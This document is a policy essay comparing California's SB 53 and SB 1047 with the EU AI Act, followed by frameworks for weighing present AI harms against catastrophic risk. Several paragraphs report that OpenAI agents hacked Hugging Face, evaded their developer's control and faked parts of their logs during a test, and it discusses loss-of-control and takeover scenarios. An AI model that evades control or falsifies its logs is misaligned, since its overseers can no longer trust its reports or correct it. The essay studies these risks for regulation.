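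The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not cover models trained with fewer, however capable they are.

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, far below the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. A low threshold lets legislators act without deciding whether extinction is possible, since a chemical attack that kills 60 people is much easier to believe in. But the law doesn't give a numerical probability at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so they are still the main forecasters.

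The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months
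- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Because each company writes its own framework, it also writes much of the standard that the state will hold it to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a new OpenAI model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, and that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without the safeguards required at that level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. A court settling such a case would have to decide what the company meant by the wording of its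 framework. A company can also loosen its framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in September 2024.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
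| Before release | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |

The main difference is that SB 1047 could have made it illegal to release a dangerous model, while SB 53 mostly makes it illegal to hide or misdescribe the danger.

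Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of where people used them. SB 53 also singles out the largest models. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties, so Newsom probably signed it more for its lighter requirements than for its scope.

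Mission Local (2026) reports that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to act against SB 1047 because they considered its concerns "hypothetical". Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Wiener has said that he was right and the critics were wrong. The attack shows that a model can evade its developer's control, but it killed nobody and caused far less damage than the threshold in either bill, so it confirms only part of the forecast.

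Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it under SB 53. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. Snow's reading can be challenged because the agents had faked parts of their logs during a test of hacking skill rather than deception.

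Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since the bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The state still has other powers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general opened an investigation in September and has since served OpenAI with a subpoena.

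### Europe's two tracks

The EU AI Act regulates some AI systems based on how people use them, and the most capable models based on what they can do.

The first track covers high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. A company that sells hiring software must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. There is no minimum number of victims, so a tool that ranks ten applicants for one job can be high-risk.

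The second track covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risks come with the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

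The 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Signatories to the final Code must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a company has more freedom to conclude that it has found none. A present harm therefore lost legal force relative to forecast catastrophes, although drafters could reply that the high-risk track already covered discrimination.

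That reply became weaker in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk track through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
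| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU gave practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, some countries had not set up their authorities, and companies faced higher costs than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. None of this implies that lawmakers consider catastrophe more important than discrimination, although systemic risk now comes first by at least 16 months.

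The delay will last much longer for some hiring tools. If a tool is on the market before December 2027, private employers can keep using it, and its maker can keep selling the same model, without meeting the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigning afterwards, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer.

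The Omnibus weakened some protections against present harms but added others. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which the Commission's original proposal did not do. It also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias.

### Two incidents under both laws

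Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 100,000 people, and in a separate incident a frontier model helps someone release a nerve agent that kills 60.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wrongful rejections | Not covered | Not covered by the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest |
| 60 deaths from a nerve agent | A catastrophe, which the developer must report within 15 days | A serious incident, which the developer must report to the EU's AI Office |

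The rejections could cost applicants more than SB 53's threshold. If each applicant lost $20,000 in pay, the total would be $2 billion. But wages from a job someone never had may not count as property, and SB 53 would not apply anyway because the system has not helped make a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped control. Applicants in California would have to rely on other law, such as the state's civil rights rules on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025. SB 53 was not meant to cover hiring, so the omission is a fault only if those other rules are inadequate.

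In Europe, the result depends on when and why the system rejects applicants. Until December 2027, applicants can use discrimination and data-protection law but not the Act's high-risk rules. After that, discrimination by a covered system could count as a serious incident, because the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes breaches of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". If a software fault made the system reject people at random, its maker might argue that it had breached nobody's fundamental rights. The maker would still have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, but might not have to report the error.

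The 60 deaths are an easy case only because a nerve agent caused them. Under SB 53, small changes to the story would make a large difference:

- If the killer used an ordinary bomb, the model's help would not count, because conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons.
- If hospital software built on the model recommended a fatal dose to 60 patients, this would probably not count either, since a medical error is not one of the listed crimes.
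- If the model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate events, no single incident would reach the threshold.
- If the killer could have found substantially the same information in a textbook, the law would exclude the risk.

In Europe, a single death can be enough to require a report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the requirement that developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives them ten days after a death. The bomb, the doses and the separate deaths could therefore all be reportable. But DLA Piper notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and a developer might argue that its model did not lead to a bombing that a person planned and carried out.

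Under SB 53, the developer would owe a penalty for failing to report the deaths, lying about the risk or breaking its own framework, but not for the deaths themselves. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can demand access to a model, require measures to reduce the risk and have the model withdrawn or recalled, although it prefers to begin with technical discussions. The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

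### How much evidence should come before regulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, describes legislators' problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments may commit themselves to rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

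Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for instance by making companies more transparent. This approach has an advantage when a law is expensive or hard to repeal. It also requires regulators to separate what AI adds to a danger from what exists without it, as SB 53 does by excluding information that is already public.

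But "evidence" can also be a slogan for people who oppose regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an article urging governments to base AI policy on evidence and not on "existential angst". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Their argument has three parts:

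1. The available evidence is a biased sample. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, and researchers more often study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before.
2. Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s.
3. A government that wants evidence-based policy should therefore begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

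The bias towards harms with precedents puts forecasts of catastrophe at a disadvantage, but dependence on companies also affects the study of present harms. For example, Britain's data-protection regulator had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation when it studied hiring tools.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so tobacco companies that kept asking for proof were questioning an established harm. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause mass deaths. The tobacco case shows that people can demand evidence in order to delay action, but they can also demand it honestly. One way to tell is to ask whether they also support rules that would produce the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues support such rules, while a company that opposes both restrictions and disclosure is much harder to believe.

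Both sides can therefore agree on disclosure, which is far less burdensome than a ban and so needs less evidence to justify it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as this kind of law. It leaves companies to manage their own risks, requires them to disclose how they do so, and should give later legislators better evidence. Its threshold for reporting incidents is too high for that aim. The Hugging Face attack provided some of the year's best evidence about loss of control, but SB 53 did not entitle California to a report on it.

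The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and let in outside investigators. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable in Europe and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

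California could require reports of near misses without lowering its definition of catastrophe, because filling in a report takes a developer very little effort. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. But lower reporting thresholds would help officials more than outside researchers, because incident reports to California are exempt from its public records law, and the annual summaries due from January 2027 will contain only anonymised totals and descriptions.

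## Four proposals for weighing present and future harms together

Californian and European law cover forecast catastrophes and present harms under separate rules, so officials can apply them without deciding which danger matters more. But a regulator with money for only one new team may have to choose between auditing hiring software and testing models for misuse. Philosophers, decision theorists and risk researchers have proposed ways to compare present and future harms without first settling whose forecast is right.

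### Reasoning within a technological horizon

In 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar set out a version of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design and use. Like Nordmann, Lazar distrusts sweeping predictions about how a technology will change the world. But he thinks waiting is a mistake when progress is fast, discoveries reach users quickly, the possible outcomes vary widely and people can still influence them. He argues that AI meets these conditions, though he grants that people dispute how quickly research reaches users.

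His method has roughly four steps:

1. Start from existing AI systems and ask which capabilities their successors could plausibly acquire.
2. Assume that the rest of the world, including its laws, companies and habits, stays much as it is.
3. Identify features of the new systems that would make particular harms or benefits more likely in that world, without predicting the overall result.
4. Look for changes in design or policy that would reduce those harms or secure those benefits.

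Lazar calls the range of futures that people can study this way the "technological horizon". His method keeps his conclusions explicitly conditional, unlike the arguments Nordmann criticized for dropping the "if".

His main example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. In 2025 he thought agents might remain too unreliable for everyday work, match a competent computer user, or go far beyond one. He could identify a hazard without predicting which would happen. Agents would tend to concentrate power, because a few large platform companies already have great power over their users and would gain more if they also controlled the agents that act for those users. Designers could respond by building agents that serve the user instead of the platform.

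Lazar also gives an example of success. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would lead to discrimination, and he credits them with keeping the harm so far smaller than their work might have led people to fear. That would make their warning a self-defeating forecast, but showing this would require evidence about what companies would have done without the warning. Some of the harm may also be unmeasured, since Britain's data-protection regulator found that many employers had not fully assessed their hiring tools for bias.

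It is harder to say where the horizon lies. Lazar thinks it probably includes "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society. He sees a real chance of such AI within a decade, and systems built that soon would resemble today's and come from the same companies. But the second step assumes a fairly stable society, which transformative AI would by definition remake. Lazar recognizes this difficulty and suggests safer tasks, such as examining what companies say they are trying to build. If a company promises a safe superintelligence but has no plan for keeping it under democratic control, ethicists can object now, whether or not the company ever succeeds.

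*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) proposes a scale of "ethics readiness" that rises as a technology matures, rather than a single cutoff. At the low end, ethicists would study people's visions of the technology and who promotes them. They would give more weight to its likely effects as those became clearer. The scale helps ethicists choose a method, but a technology's maturity is a poor guide to its importance. De Jong's own example, quantum computing, is immature but could undermine the security of today's computer networks.

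Hiring audits and misuse tests both concern existing systems and their near successors, so both fall within Lazar's horizon. His method would give the regulator a better list of what each team might prevent, but the regulator would still not know how likely each "if" is, or how to compare a lost job with a disabled hospital. Lazar argues that whether attention to one issue reduces attention to another is an empirical matter. That is true of public debate, but when a budget is fixed, money given to one team is unavailable to the other.

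### Replacing "near-term" and "long-term"

Some of the rivalry between present and future harms comes from the words people use for them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things:

- capabilities: whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI
- impacts: whether the consequences are immediate or far in the future
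- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it
- extremity: whether to study harms of every size or concentrate on the largest

All four are matters of degree, and confusing them leads people to argue about the wrong thing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed.

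Separating capabilities from impacts also brings neglected problems into view. The table uses their two dimensions, with some examples added:

| | Immediate effects | Distant or lasting effects |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Hiring software rejects qualified applicants | Biased decisions entrench inequality, and people stop expecting privacy |
| Much more advanced AI | Agents replace many office workers soon after their release | Humanity permanently loses control of its future |

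People who call bias "near-term" and extinction "long-term" tend to overlook the lasting effects of current AI and the immediate effects of advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own work on the lasting effects of current and slightly more advanced AI because they thought others had neglected them.

In these terms, the regulator's two options differ little in capabilities, because both teams would examine systems that companies already use or sell. They differ mainly in certainty and extremity, since biased hiring is better understood but a successful attack would be worse. The regulator therefore has to decide how much certainty to give up for a chance of preventing a larger harm. It could compare expected values, or it could give extra weight to people who already bear heavy burdens. Clearer labels show that the two sides disagree about this tradeoff, but not how the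 regulator should make it.

The two labels would fit even worse if present harms could build up to a catastrophe, because work on those harms would reduce both dangers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a reason to think they could. Writers on existential risk usually imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, ends or permanently damages civilisation. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it might once have survived.

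Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed agreement about basic facts, and hackers have taken over poorly secured household devices. Mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments too distrustful to cooperate drift into war. No machine has tried to destroy humanity, and none of the earlier problems would have caused the collapse alone.

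One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario also requires several things to go badly wrong together, and each added requirement makes it less likely. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulation less plausible than a decisive event, but even if that is right, both could be very unlikely.

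The two kinds of catastrophe would need different defences. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight for the most advanced systems, and a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share data about harms that may be building on each other. Financial supervisors already do something similar when they look for risks that could spread from bank to bank. But nobody knows at what point accumulated harms become dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question and the calculation of combined risks to later research.

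Without those numbers, the argument could support almost any budget. Even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction has a large expected value, and anyone could claim that hiring audits strengthen society enough to achieve one, which no study could confirm or refute. Campaigners against present harms would then rely on the same unmeasurable probabilities that they criticise others for using.

The accumulation argument also changes why present harms matter. If the regulator funded audits only because discrimination might help bring down civilisation, it would have no reason to help applicants whose rejection did not add to that risk. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms do not threaten humanity's existence. Work on those harms also needs funding, and the argument provides no basis for deciding how much.

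### A ranking by 272 experts

Another approach is to ask many experts to judge all the dangers on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 people from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

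The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new protections:

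| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

These risks are practically tied, so their order means little. The list also combines present and future harms, which are usually treated separately. False information is already causing harm, while mass killing with AI-designed weapons is a forecast. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With "pragmatic" protections, five stayed above 10%, including weapons, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

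The experts agreed much less when they chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them, compared with the 12.5% that random choices would have given each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. In the severity ratings, most experts expected substantial harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe, the number that matters most to the regulator.

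Some also disagreed about what counts as harm caused by AI. One panellist described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. A better blood test exists, but the patients' insurance might not pay for it. The panellist asked whether researchers should count every death linked to the formula or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented.

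The Delphi method reduces some problems of authority. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the others, and Saeri and colleagues published the data and many of the experts' reasons. Only 4% of the panellists who named their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, so the ranking does not depend on inside access. But nearly all the panellists had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think AI is safe seldom choose that work. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts are not proven forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts were much more worried about extinction than superforecasters were.

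The severity ratings are also hard to compare because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 84 people judged weapons and cyberattacks while 34 judged environmental harm. A risk could rank higher because its specialists are more pessimistic, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

The scale also contains value judgements on which AI experts have no special authority. Equating a million deaths with a $100 billion loss, if taken literally, values each life at $100,000, while American regulators commonly use more than $10 million. Human extinction falls in the same category as a $100 billion loss, so the ranking can't show whether extinction should come first. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest a separate study to improve the scale.

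Even a perfect ranking of dangers would not show which projects to fund first, because that also depends on how much each project would reduce the danger and what it would cost. Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that pragmatic protections would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for each of two dangers, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. If one set of protections cost a hundred times as much as the other, the regulator should fund the cheaper one first. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about costs, and they described the protections so briefly that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

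### Choosing what does well across many probabilities

Lazar's horizon, clearer labels and the Delphi ranking all leave the regulator without an agreed probability of catastrophe. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making around 2000 for decisions without one. Analysts look for options that do reasonably well across many forecasts, rather than the best option for one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early example in which analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two. They ran the policies through a computer model with up to 1,611 combinations of assumptions to find the conditions under which the mixture did better than taxes alone.

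Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, say people should first discard any "dominated" option, meaning one that another option at least matches in every case and beats in some. They say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways.

Suppose the regulator faces three estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: a sceptic's 0.01%, 0.4%, which is close to the superforecasters' median in the tournament, and 3%, the AI experts' median. It has three options, measured in invented units of good, with *p* as the probability of catastrophe:

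- Work on present harms yields 40, whatever the probability.
- Work on catastrophe yields 10,000*p*.
- Shared measures, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, yield 25 + 5,000*p*.

If the regulator split the money equally between present harms and catastrophe, and each half achieved half as much, it would get 20 + 5,000*p*. Shared measures are five units better at every probability, so the equal split is dominated. None of the three original options dominates another:

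| Chance of catastrophe | Present harms | Catastrophe | Shared measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40 | 1 | 25.5 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 3% | 40 | 300 | 175 |

In decision theory, an option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have achieved. At 3%, for example, shared measures achieve 175 when the regulator could have had 300, so their regret is 125. The minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Analysts can also divide each option's result by the best attainable one and choose the option whose lowest share is highest.

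| | Largest regret | Worst share of the best attainable result |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 260 | 13% |
| Catastrophe | 39 | 2.5% |
| Shared measures | 125 | 58% |

Three rules meant to protect the regulator against being wrong each lead it to fund a different team. Under minimax regret, the regulator funds catastrophe work, which never falls more than 39 units short of the best option. Under the worst-share rule, it funds shared measures, which always achieve at least 58% of what was possible. Under maximin, applied to the units themselves, it funds work on present harms, which always yields at least 40 units.

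The two rules still disagree when the budget can be divided. If each additional pound has the same effect as the last, minimax regret puts about 74% of the money into catastrophe work and the rest into shared measures, while the worst-share rule puts about 5% into catastrophe work and 95% into shared measures.

The rules differ because they treat large stakes differently. Minimax regret counts every lost unit equally, so the 3% estimate, where there is most to lose, has the greatest influence. If the highest estimate were 1%, the largest regret for shared measures would be 25 and they would win. The result changes at about 1.3%, so whoever decides which estimates are credible may also decide where the money goes. Raising the highest estimate above 3% would not change the winner under the worst-share rule, because shared measures always achieve more than half of the best result. But under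 that rule, losing half of 40 units is as bad as losing half of 300. If a unit is a person spared serious harm, the second loss leaves 130 more people unprotected than the first.

Many advocates of robust decision-making accept any option whose regret is small enough, rather than looking for the best score. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small, so the people deciding presumably have to set the limit themselves. In the example, a limit of 50 lost units would allow only catastrophe work, while a requirement to achieve at least half of the best result would allow only shared measures.

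Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that robustness may rely on probabilities unnoticed. Suppose the regulator prefers the option that comes out best for the largest number of estimates. Each option wins once in the original table. If a sceptic adds estimates of 0.001%, 0.05% and 0.1%, work on present harms wins four times out of six. Counting estimates treats them all as equally likely, although the method is meant for people who can't say how likely each estimate is. Mogensen and Thorstad think advocates may be able to answer this worry, but note that the method is too new for anyone to have seen whether it leads to good results over the long run.

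Climate researchers already use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 versions of the models that economists use to compare climate policies, and ranks policies by their largest regret across them. As its title indicates, allowing for the chance that any one model is wrong strengthens the case for faster cuts. Such models put climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions on a common scale. The regulator has no comparable model for a fair chance at a job and a prevented attack, and the units in the example were invented.

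Better science could narrow the range of probabilities and improve the estimates of what each team would achieve, but it could not determine how much an unfair rejection matters compared with a death, or whether to limit the number of people left unprotected or the share of possible good lost. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that choosing a policy under uncertainty requires both knowledge and values, and that in a democracy economists try to base their measure of welfare on the population's values. A regulator that calls its choice "robust" has therefore made a value judgement, and the people affected can dispute it only if the regulator states it.
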